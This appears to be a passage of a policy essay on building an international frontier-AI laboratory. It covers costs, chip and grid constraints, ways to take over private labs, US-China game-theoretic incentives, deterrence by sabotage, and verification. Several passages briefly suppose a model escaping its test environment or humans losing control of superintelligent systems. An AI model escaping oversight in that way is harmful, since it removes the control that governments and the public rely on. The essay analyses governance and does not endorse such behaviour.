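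These measures are strongest while a model is in storage. To use the model, the project has to decrypt it on working chips in a host country. The host government could wait until then to send in soldiers, but it would also have to stop the other countries from using the switches, perhaps by cutting the lines that carry their commands. Engineers could design the chips to stop unless they kept receiving permission from abroad, but no hardware at this scale can yet withstand a government that physically possesses it.

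Members that supply chips or chipmaking machines could still make a seizure less worthwhile by refusing to sell the host any more. This would matter a great deal if the host needed years to improve on the stolen model, but very little if the model could already design its own successors. A small host such as Singapore would be easier to deter this way than the United States.

Even if no one seized it, the project might escape its members' supervision. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could be powerful compared with any single signatory state.

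### Holding the council to account

CERN's Council has to publish audited accounts, and its delegates answer to their own governments. States can take unresolved disputes over the convention to the International Court of Justice. These checks are enough for a physics laboratory, whose worst likely failure is wasted money. But the immunity that protects an international laboratory from its host country also protects it from lawsuits by people it has harmed. If MAGIC released a system that caused a disaster, there might be no national court that could hear the victims' case. The treaty would therefore need its own tribunal and a compensation fund.

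CFG's board would have no formal outside oversight, and members of its mission board would propose their own successors, subject to the politicians' approval. This would protect the experts from sudden political purges, but it could also let a like-minded group keep choosing its own successors for years. I think the partly public audits are the better safeguard, as long as neither the director nor the politicians can decide which parts to publish.

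Hastings-Woodhouse would rather give a board of technical experts binding power to approve or reject new training runs. The board could make reversible decisions by a simple majority but would need a larger majority for irreversible ones. The experts would understand the evidence better than politicians, but they would be unelected. A multinational laboratory could require both bodies to agree before a run or a release, so the experts could stop something dangerous but not impose a system that governments did not want.

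Any board depends on what the laboratory tells it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a team to estimate risks, separate from the people who manage them, and a formal channel for staff to object anonymously. Someone would have to resolve each objection, not just record it. Urgent warnings would go directly to the leadership, as they do in CRITIC, the network American agencies have used for urgent intelligence since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A multinational council would also have to agree who receives the warning first, because a government that learned of a dangerous new capability an hour early could use that hour to copy it.

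## Money, computing power and the transfer of private laboratories

Hogarth did not say who would pay for the Island. The most detailed budget for a public laboratory on this scale comes from CFG, whose laboratory would have the invention of trustworthy AI as its core mission. In 2024 CFG put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Its itemised estimate comes to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost over three years | Assumption |
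|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts (MW) |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | About 43 per cent on top of the price of the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
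| Other running costs | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

The electricity figure looks too high. CFG assumed that the computers would run at 80 per cent of capacity and that cooling and other overheads would add a quarter to the power they drew. Three years of electricity would then cost

470 MW × 1.25 × 0.8 × 26,280 hours × €70 per megawatt-hour ≈ €0.9 billion.

The connections come out about €0.6 billion too low on CFG's own percentages, so the two errors roughly cancel.

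Each superchip contains two B200 chips, and a B200 does about two and a half times as much work as an H100. The laboratory would therefore have the computing power of about a million H100s. At 40 per cent of capacity, it would perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to repeat GPT-4's training in about 15 hours. CFG would spread the chips over up to five campuses, and one campus on its own would need three days to repeat the training.

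CFG chose this size to match the leading companies in 2026, but those companies have since moved well ahead. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with about twice the computing power of CFG's laboratory. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports that single sites now draw between 300 MW and more than a gigawatt (1,000 MW). At CFG's prices, a gigawatt of computers would cost about €52 billion to buy and house, and staff and running costs would bring the three-year total to nearly €60 billion. That is a reasonable guess for one frontier site today, although prices have changed since 2024 and the leading companies each use several sites.

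An exclusive facility might need much less money and computing power, if the ban on rival work held. CFG wants a large laboratory because customers choose the best model, so a project that is slightly too small may earn almost nothing. MAGIC would have no legal competitors, and its first task would be to find safer designs at the level of GPT-4. About 20,000 H100s, a fiftieth of CFG's computing power, could train a model of that size in a month. The equipment and buildings would cost about €500 million. But a facility built to take over the companies' current models and improve on them would need much closer to the €60 billion.

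### Six days of spending

Amazon plans capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together, they plan to spend up to about $740 billion. CFG's laboratory would cost €31.5 billion over three years, an average of €10.5 billion a year. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about $12 billion a year, or 1.6 per cent of the four companies' planned spending for 2026.

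British budgets are far smaller still. DSIT (2025), then Britain's technology department, planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. At $1.32 to the pound, £60 million is about $80 million, which the four companies spend in an hour. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million for AISI without giving a period. If the £120 million has to last four years, AISI will have about £90 million a year in total, or one per cent of the annual cost of CFG's laboratory.

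Britain is also funding two new public AI laboratories, led by Oxford and University College London. They will share up to £60 million over six years, or £5 million a year each, plus computing time worth tens of millions of pounds, according to DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. Jakob Foerster, who leads the Oxford laboratory, accepts that Britain cannot win by outspending the largest companies and wants to find more efficient ways for AI to learn. That is a sensible use of a small budget, but Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict this kind of research.

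The comparison with the companies is rough. Capital spending leaves out wages and electricity, which CFG included. It also leaves out some leases, and Microsoft has changed its accounting so that more of its future data centre leases will fall outside the total, as Hindustan Times' *The new maths* (2026) explains. But much of the $740 billion has nothing to do with training frontier models. Amazon's share includes warehouses, and all the companies except Meta rent large numbers of computers to other businesses. Servers account for only about 60 per cent of Alphabet's spending, according to Mint's *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex* (2026).

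The companies can also build on years of earlier purchases. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' lifetime capital spending at more than $2 trillion. A new laboratory would start with nothing, so matching a company's spending for a year would still leave it well behind.

### Bottlenecks

A laboratory with enough money might still have to wait for computing capacity. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and he expected the same in 2027. A government that ordered 200,000 chips tomorrow would queue behind customers who place larger orders every year.

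A ban on frontier research elsewhere would shorten that queue, but perhaps not by much. Companies would still want chips to run the models they already had, and Jassy thinks businesses have only begun to use AI on a large scale. The facility could instead buy or rent computers companies had been using for training. This would be the quickest way to get computing power, but few of the existing buildings would be nearly secure enough for MAGIC.

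Memory is a separate constraint. An AI chip spends much of its time fetching a model's weights, so manufacturers stack fast memory beside the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of this memory, and a new factory takes years to build. Hindustan Times lists higher memory costs among the pressures on big technology companies' cash flow.

Staff pay could cost far more than CFG budgeted. Its average of €500,000 is generous by public standards, but CFG notes that companies offer the best researchers millions of dollars in equity. Suppose the facility needed 300 leading researchers, in line with Scher and colleagues' guess that perhaps a few hundred are critical, and paid each of them $10 million a year. That would cost $3 billion (€2.6 billion) a year, while CFG's budget for all staff is €1.5 billion. Member governments would find it harder to justify these salaries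 to voters than to find the money.

A ban would weaken the researchers' bargaining position, because no one else could legally pay them for the same work. But they could still refuse to join, since many have become rich from their shares and could retire or move to narrow AI. CFG also proposes using computing power to attract researchers, as it has drawn many academics to companies. That might work well for an exclusive facility, since it would be the only place with enough computers for the experiments they wanted to run.

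### What Britain could host

With cooling and other overheads, CFG's 470 MW of computers would need about 590 MW from the grid. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that Britain has only about 2,000 MW of data centres connected, so this one laboratory would add nearly 30 per cent. About 315 data centre projects are waiting to connect another 73,000 MW, which is more than the 45,000 MW that the whole of Great Britain was using at the peak on 11 February 2026.

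Developers can wait seven or eight years for a grid connection, as National Law Review's *The New Race for Power* reports. The queue grew so long partly because a place in it cost very little, and many of the projects may never be built. In July, Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation that closed in September, proposed measures to deter speculators. Developers would have to show they had a credible user for the site and put up a returnable security of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Connecting New GB Data Centres*. For a 590 MW site, the security would be £140–420 million, and the upper figure is seven years of AISI's basic budget. The developer would lose the security if the project fell through.

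The government could shorten the wait by giving the facility priority. It is already considering ways to reserve grid capacity for projects of national importance, and Ofgem is working on rules that would let developers build their own high-voltage connections. The delay matters more than the price of electricity, even though British industrial electricity is among the most expensive in the developed world. At three times the price CFG assumed, three years of power would cost about €2.6 billion, less than a tenth of the total budget.

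Britain has little public computing power to contribute. Its largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. CFG's laboratory would have over 180 times as much computing power. In 2025 the government planned to expand its public computing for AI research twentyfold, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Twenty Isambards would have about 109,000 chips, a ninth of what CFG wanted. *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new £750 million national supercomputer is not due until 2030.

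Britain could therefore provide a site if ministers moved it to the front of the queue, but it could not pay for the facility alone. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the government's entire AI package for autumn 2026 at just over £700 million, while one year of CFG's laboratory would cost about £9 billion.

### ITER, and why computers are easier

Sharing a project's cost among several countries can raise the total. The EU, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea signed the agreement for ITER, the fusion experiment in southern France, in 2006. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and planned to produce the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. Estimates of the cost now exceed €20 billion, and the schedule that ITER's managers presented in 2024 has research starting in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039. The machine due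 in 2034 would be more complete than the one planned for 2016, so the 18-year gap slightly overstates the delay.

Difficult physics and engineering caused some of this, but so did the way the members shared the work. They contribute mostly components instead of cash, because each wanted its own industry to learn how to make them, so several countries make parts of the same machine. Some sections of the reactor vessel arrived with edges that did not line up, and pipes in the heat shields cracked, so engineers had to repair parts weighing hundreds of tonnes. MAGIC's members would be tempted to divide the contracts in the same way. CFG warns against putting computers in every participating country, because that would make training much less efficient.

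Supporters of a public laboratory can reply that a computer cluster is much easier to build than a fusion reactor. The chips are standard products that have already worked elsewhere. A data centre can also start running in stages, while a reactor must be complete before it produces any fusion. CFG notes that if the project failed, its owners could rent out the computers. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got a cluster of 100,000 chips running in Memphis in about four months by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines for some of the power.

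This reply is convincing about the computers but less so about the rest of the facility, because xAI did not have to negotiate a treaty, agree on a host country or build to a standard meant to keep out foreign intelligence agencies. Negotiations over ITER's site alone lasted until 2005, with France and Japan competing for it. Delay would also leave an AI laboratory with outdated plans. CFG's choice of 200,000 chips was out of date within two years, whereas a fusion reactor that opens late can still do the experiments its designers planned.

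A large overrun might still be affordable. If CFG's equipment and buildings cost four times the estimate, as ITER's construction has, the bill would be €98 billion, which the four companies spend in about two months.

### Moving existing laboratories

Taking over existing laboratories would save much of the time needed to build new ones, because they already have staff, models, computers and contracts with suppliers. Conjecture also asked for this. There are at least five ways to do it.

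The companies could merge voluntarily. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. But OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified. Companies would also need an exemption from competition law, and Anthropic's shareholders would have to approve a sale of all or most of its assets. A merger could cost governments little at first if the shareholders accepted a stake in the new laboratory. They would then expect the laboratory to make money, a pressure Hogarth wanted to remove.

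A simpler option would be a contract under which governments could own the site, the computers and the models, and pay a company to run them. The United States built much of the Manhattan Project this way. DuPont ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Contractors still run almost all of the United States' national laboratories. Governments would need a budget and a carefully written contract but would not have to buy the company. The Defense Production Act already lets the American government put its orders ahead of private ones. The main weakness is that the company's other staff could continue frontier research elsewhere unless the law forbade it.

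Under a licence, the facility would get a copy of a company's models and methods, and perhaps the right to modify them. The company would keep its own copy, so a licence would not take anything out of private hands unless it came with a ban. A narrower licence could let the facility use the models only over the internet. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will be public but will depend on private models for much of its work. According to HM Treasury, it will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

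Buying the companies would be very expensive. Anthropic was valued at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026. That would pay for CFG's laboratory for about 145 years and is roughly the British government's total annual spending. A buyer would normally have to offer more than the market price, and would still have to deal with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other companies. The researchers could also take the money for their shares and leave.

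Companies have found a cheaper way to absorb a rival than buying it. CFG notes that in 2024 Microsoft hired 85 per cent of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models, and left the company in existence. A public facility could do the same, but Inflection agreed because it was struggling to compete, and Anthropic does not have that reason to sell.

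Governments could also take the laboratories by law. In the United States this would almost certainly require an act of Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority. The constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and the court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as such property. A seizure could therefore cost nearly as much as a purchase. Britain's Parliament could nationalise Google DeepMind's company in London, but Alphabet would still have copies of the models in the United States. A democratic government also could not force the researchers to keep working.

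The price depends heavily on the order in which governments act. They usually owe much less compensation, and sometimes none, when they prohibit a dangerous activity than when they take property for their own use. If frontier research became illegal outside the multinational laboratory, every company would be in a position similar to Inflection's. Each company's unreleased models and research staff would be worth much less to it, so it might license the models and release the staff on reasonable terms. It could keep selling its existing products if the law allowed.

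Much of the cost would then fall on shareholders instead of taxpayers. Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation rests largely on models it has not built yet, so a ban could wipe out a good part of it. Because the company has floated, those losses would reach ordinary investors and pension funds as well as the founders and venture capitalists. Shareholders would lobby against the ban before it passed and sue if it did. Their opposition may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of the computers.

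If a ban came long before the facility opened, researchers would scatter while they waited. Governments would probably do best to first sign contracts to run the facility, then bring the ban into force on the day it opened.

No one seems to have written the practical plan for transforming the companies that Hogarth's essay called for. CFG has worked out a legal form for its laboratory, a Joint Undertaking under EU law, which lets public bodies and companies run a project together. However, this would create a new organisation with companies as partners, not transform the existing companies. Brundage has described how companies could hand over their computing power in stages, and Forethought has described how they could buy shares in an international project. A full plan would also have to specify who owns the existing model weights, what happens to the companies' customers and data centre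 leases, and how much the shareholders get.

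## Whether the United States and China would join, and what Britain could offer

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier AI, and Britain controls neither government. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) explains why neither has wanted a binding agreement. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it sees no reason to limit them by treaty. China cannot accept outside inspectors with access to secret model weights and training methods. Joining an exclusive facility would be a much bigger concession than accepting inspections, because both countries would have to close their own projects.

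### Race or join

Suppose each government can either join the facility or keep racing, openly or in secret. The scores below are invented, but their order is plausible. Winning alone is worth 10 points, sharing a joint laboratory 6, an even race 3 and being left behind 0. A catastrophe, such as losing control of a superintelligent system, takes 100 points from both countries, whoever caused it. If either country races, a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe lowers each country's expected score by 5 points.

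| United States | China | Payoffs (US, China) if racing is safe | Payoffs with a 5% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | Joins | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Races | Joins | 10, 0 | 5, −5 |
| Joins | Races | 0, 10 | −5, 5 |
| Races | Races | 3, 3 | −2, −2 |

If racing is safe, each government does better by racing, no matter what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and get a payoff of 3 when they could have had 6 by holding back.

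The 5 per cent risk turns the game into what game theorists call a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but will lose it if one of them leaves to chase a hare. If China joins, the United States gets 6 by joining and only 5 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But if China races, the United States gets −2 by racing too and −5 by joining. It is therefore stable for both to join, and also for both to race. A government that fears a catastrophe will join only if it believes that the other government fears one too.

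With these numbers the change comes at a risk of 4 per cent. Below that, an agreement needs verification. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe from racing, and *d* the chance that inspectors catch a secret project early enough for the other country to restart its own. A cheat gets 10 if nobody notices and 3 if somebody does, less the cost of the risk. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

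6 ≥ 10(1 − *d*) + 3*d* − 100*p*, which simplifies to 7*d* + 100*p* ≥ 4.

A government that thinks it is well ahead will expect more than 3 from an open race. If it expects 7, the condition becomes 3*d* + 100*p* ≥ 4. The next table gives the lowest chance of detection that would deter each kind of country from cheating.

| Chance of catastrophe from racing | Country in an even race | Country that expects to win |
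|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | Impossible |
| 1% | 43% | 100% |
| 2% | 29% | 67% |
| 3% | 14% | 33% |
| 4% or more | 0% | 0% |

A country that leads in AI and sees no danger in it will not join, even if inspections catch every violation. President Trump's position, at least in public, is close to this. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, he told reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

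A larger share of the benefits might persuade the leader to keep the agreement. If the leader got 8 from the joint laboratory and the follower 4, the leader would keep it even with risk at zero, as long as inspectors caught two cheats in three. Forethought's proposal to give the United States 52 per cent of the equity follows similar logic. The follower could accept the smaller share if it expected to lose the race badly. If it expected a payoff of 1 from open racing, it would also need to face a two-in-three chance of detection to keep the agreement.

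The results depend heavily on beliefs about risk. The joint laboratory could also cause a catastrophe, so the relevant figure is the extra risk from racing. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk and the laboratory 2 per cent, the 3 per cent row would apply. The size of the loss matters just as much. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent. People who take extinction seriously will therefore tend to find joining obviously right, while those who see AI as an ordinary technology will find it absurd. Verification would mainly affect the decisions of people between these views. A government might also trust its own secret project more than an open race, in which case it would need a higher chance of detection than the table gives.

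### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave a rival account in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival approach superintelligence, because it could lose its independence if the rival's project succeeded and its population if the project went wrong. It would sabotage the project first, starting with covert interference and escalating to cyber-attacks or, in the end, strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It would not require a signed agreement, and they thought it already described the situation of the AI powers.

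Deterrence could restrain a confident leader where inspections alone cannot. Suppose China would wreck a secret American project instead of merely restarting its own, so that the United States would get 0 instead of 7 if it were caught cheating. Even if it saw no risk of catastrophe, the United States would then keep an agreement worth 6 if the chance of detection were at least 40 per cent. Restraint would be worth less without a joint laboratory. If it were worth 3, the chance of detection would have to be at least 70 per cent.

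So deterrence also depends on finding the project and deciding that it justifies an attack. AI improves gradually, without an event as clear as a missile launch, so the evidence would be as ambiguous as it is for treaty inspectors. Destroying a data centre also would not destroy any copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

Deterrence would also leave research with private companies, as long as they stayed below whatever level provoked an attack. Deterrence might still lead to an agreement eventually. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

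### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. At the September summit in Washington they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described plans for the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and keep them under human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

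The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. President Biden and Xi had agreed a narrower version in 2024, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi also called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

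None of this limits what either country may build. A channel for reporting incidents could still be useful, because in a stag hunt each side needs to know what the other fears. If Chinese officials reported that a model had escaped its test environment, the Americans would learn something about both the risk and how seriously Beijing took it. But each government would choose what to report, and would have good reason to leave out its most advanced military work.

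Cooperation on chips, however, is declining. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said after the meeting that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. In September, Trump had said he did not want to open American AI to China while the United States was ahead. An exclusive facility that included China would have to give Chinese scientists some access to this technology.

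Trump's position on rules at home is more mixed. *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that on the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Yet on 29 September he had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

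The accord could help a later treaty slightly, because auditors who learn to examine frontier companies would have much of the experience international inspectors need. But a voluntary accord would not oblige a company to show foreign inspectors its audit results, and a company that found the audits too intrusive could withdraw.

China has been more willing to support international bodies, at least in its official statements. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it backed discussions within the United Nations about an institution to govern AI and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has a similar emphasis. China would probably see a facility run by the United States and its allies as such a group. A facility that China helped to found under the UN would be easier to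 reconcile with its stated position.

When Dario Amodei called in September for AI companies to slow down, Chinese state media described the call as a disguised attempt to contain China, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026). The Soviet Union said much the same about the Baruch Plan.

China should find an agreement more attractive than the United States does, because it is behind. In the model, a follower that expects a payoff of 1 from an open race would keep an equal agreement at zero risk if inspectors caught 44 per cent of cheats, while no level of detection would satisfy the leader. China's speeches fit this, but any country that is losing a race can gain by asking everyone to slow down, so the speeches are weak evidence of what China would sign. Letting foreign inspectors into a Huawei data centre would be much better evidence.

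### A UN watchdog or American standards

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with Finland's president, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

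The call's signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, so it has support beyond Europe. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The call is not binding and does not define the levels of capability that would bring states together. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed it the same day (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026).

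Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued that a worldwide treaty would be too slow, because it would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could use existing laws against them. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he suggests that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour. Such penalties might work against a company that breaks into someone else's computers, but they would do little about one that was carefully and legally building something nobody could control.

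OpenAI published an alternative, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on the same day as the call. OpenAI wants the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards, including standards for AI that develops its own successors. National institutes in Britain, India, Japan and elsewhere would agree on common benchmarks and ways to classify incidents. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reports that OpenAI would have the American government's testing centre coordinate these institutes.

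OpenAI's proposed standards would not automatically lead to licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, and each country would decide whether to put them into law. This makes the plan much easier for Washington to accept than a UN watchdog. OpenAI also argued that leading the effort would strengthen US and allied networks (Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*). This may persuade an American president, but it gives China a reason to stay out.

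OpenAI used to be more ambitious. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published two months before Conjecture's paper, it suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI improved each year. It also suggested that an international authority would inspect any effort above a certain capability or amount of compute. The joint project was close to a "CERN for AI", and OpenAI was one of the companies that would have had to join.

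OpenAI has recently moved partway back towards its earlier position. On 30 November 2026 its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards. Companies are therefore in a stag hunt as well, and Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

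Altman and Brockman proposed basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A tester could measure this on a text the developer had never seen, which is easier than deciding whether something counts as "superintelligent". But the tester would need access to unreleased models, and the company could hide a better one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for companies that broke the rules. OpenAI has separately promised to argue for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

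### What Britain can offer

Britain has little power to force others to join. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that it lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. If Britain required companies to join an international laboratory in return for access to its market, they could afford to leave.

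Britain's best asset is expertise. AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press (2026). A small British team can therefore know things about American models that the American government would otherwise have to learn from the companies. Governments that want to judge the risk for themselves have few other sources of such expertise, and in the model above, their judgments appear to matter most to whether a country joins.

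Burnham also wants Britain to be an "honest broker", and staying off the September call may have helped him avoid taking a side. But the United States and China set up their dialogue without a broker, and Chinese officials may doubt that Britain could be neutral when it is a close intelligence partner of the United States.

The G20 presidency gives Britain a year to set the agenda for a group that includes the United States and China. Since the G20 works by consensus, either country can remove anything it dislikes from the final text. Trump wrote in September that the only "guardrails" AI needed were a strong and smart president, so the Manchester Compact will probably have to be mild for the United States to sign it.

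Verification technology may be a better investment. Coleman and Lawrence want the 2026 AI Taskforce to work out which devices a US-China agreement would need, buy the most valuable ones from firms such as Amodo in Sheffield, and let those firms test them on critical infrastructure. This work could begin before either country agreed to anything, and both might want the results later.

Middle powers have helped develop technology for verifying arms control before. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists developed an "information barrier", a device that could help inspectors confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without showing them how it was made. A similar device could address China's objection to exposing its model weights by confirming how much computing a data centre had done without revealing the model. In 1976 Sweden proposed an international group of scientists to study how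 to detect underground nuclear tests. Its work became the basis for the seismic network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, and the network has detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests. Despite this technical success, the treaty has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

Coleman and Lawrence also see an opportunity in biosecurity, because American and Chinese concerns about AI overlap there. Both governments would suffer if a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, and neither would gain much advantage by allowing it. AISI could help them agree on tests for that one danger. This would be a much smaller step than sharing a laboratory. But in the model, each government's willingness to join depends on whether it thinks the other sees the risk, and a joint test would be some evidence that the other does.

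### Losing access twice

Trump, citing national security, ordered the export controls that cut AISI off from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. The controls applied to every foreign user, and Anthropic chose to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI in September, weeks after the June controls had ended, so this was a separate measure. It affected only AISI's chance to test the model early, and it reportedly ended in October.

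The two measures may still have had the same cause. Coleman and Lawrence write that an informal licensing system replaced the June controls, and that access to the most capable models now requires the American government's consent. If Anthropic was waiting for that consent in September, the government caused both interruptions. If Anthropic made the decision itself, Britain has two separate problems, because either a president or a company can cut off British experts' access.

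Both possibilities are bad for Britain's plan to coordinate other governments, because AISI can lose access to the newest models at a few hours' notice. Britain would also find it hard to press for the closure of American laboratories while asking Washington to restore British testers' access.

Coleman and Lawrence suggest offering American companies favourable terms for data centres in Britain in return for guaranteed access to their models. The companies would then have property in Britain and a contractual reason to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf. This might discourage another cut-off, but a company would still have to obey an order issued on national security grounds. The arrangement would also give Britain more to lose if the companies' frontier research moved to an international site.

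### National bans that grow into a treaty

The Montreal Protocol grew out of national bans, roughly as Hausenloy and colleagues imagine an AI treaty would. By about 1980, the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol in 1987. At first it required only partial cuts, but later amendments required a complete phase-out, and every UN member eventually joined.

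The incentives to cooperate were much better for CFCs than they are for AI. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that it was worthwhile for the United States, the leading producer, even if other countries did little. Chemical companies such as DuPont could also sell substitutes, whereas an AI company that gave up frontier models would have nothing equivalent to sell. Members of the Montreal Protocol also stopped trading in CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive.

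Cheating was also easier to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this without entering a factory because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample, whereas a training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. Emissions fell again after the findings became public.

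National bans could still come first in countries with little frontier research to give up. These would establish the legal language and show that narrow AI could continue under a ban. But a ban in Norway would not slow developers in California, and an American ban without a Chinese one would, at least in Trump's view, be the worst of the possible outcomes for the United States.

### A coalition of middle powers

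Middle powers could also start without the United States and China. Coleman and Lawrence propose that Britain bring together the democracies that control important parts of the chip supply chain, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Together these countries could refuse to supply chipmaking machines or memory chips to a country that rejected inspections, which would make racing harder. Britain could not make as serious a threat alone.

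Of those three, only the Netherlands signed the September call. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, did not sign either, and it depends on the United States for its defence. The United States has already used its influence to stop the Netherlands selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. It could put at least as much pressure on a coalition that tried to withhold chips from American companies. Wilkinson and colleagues also observe that many middle powers are less keen on strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier AI.

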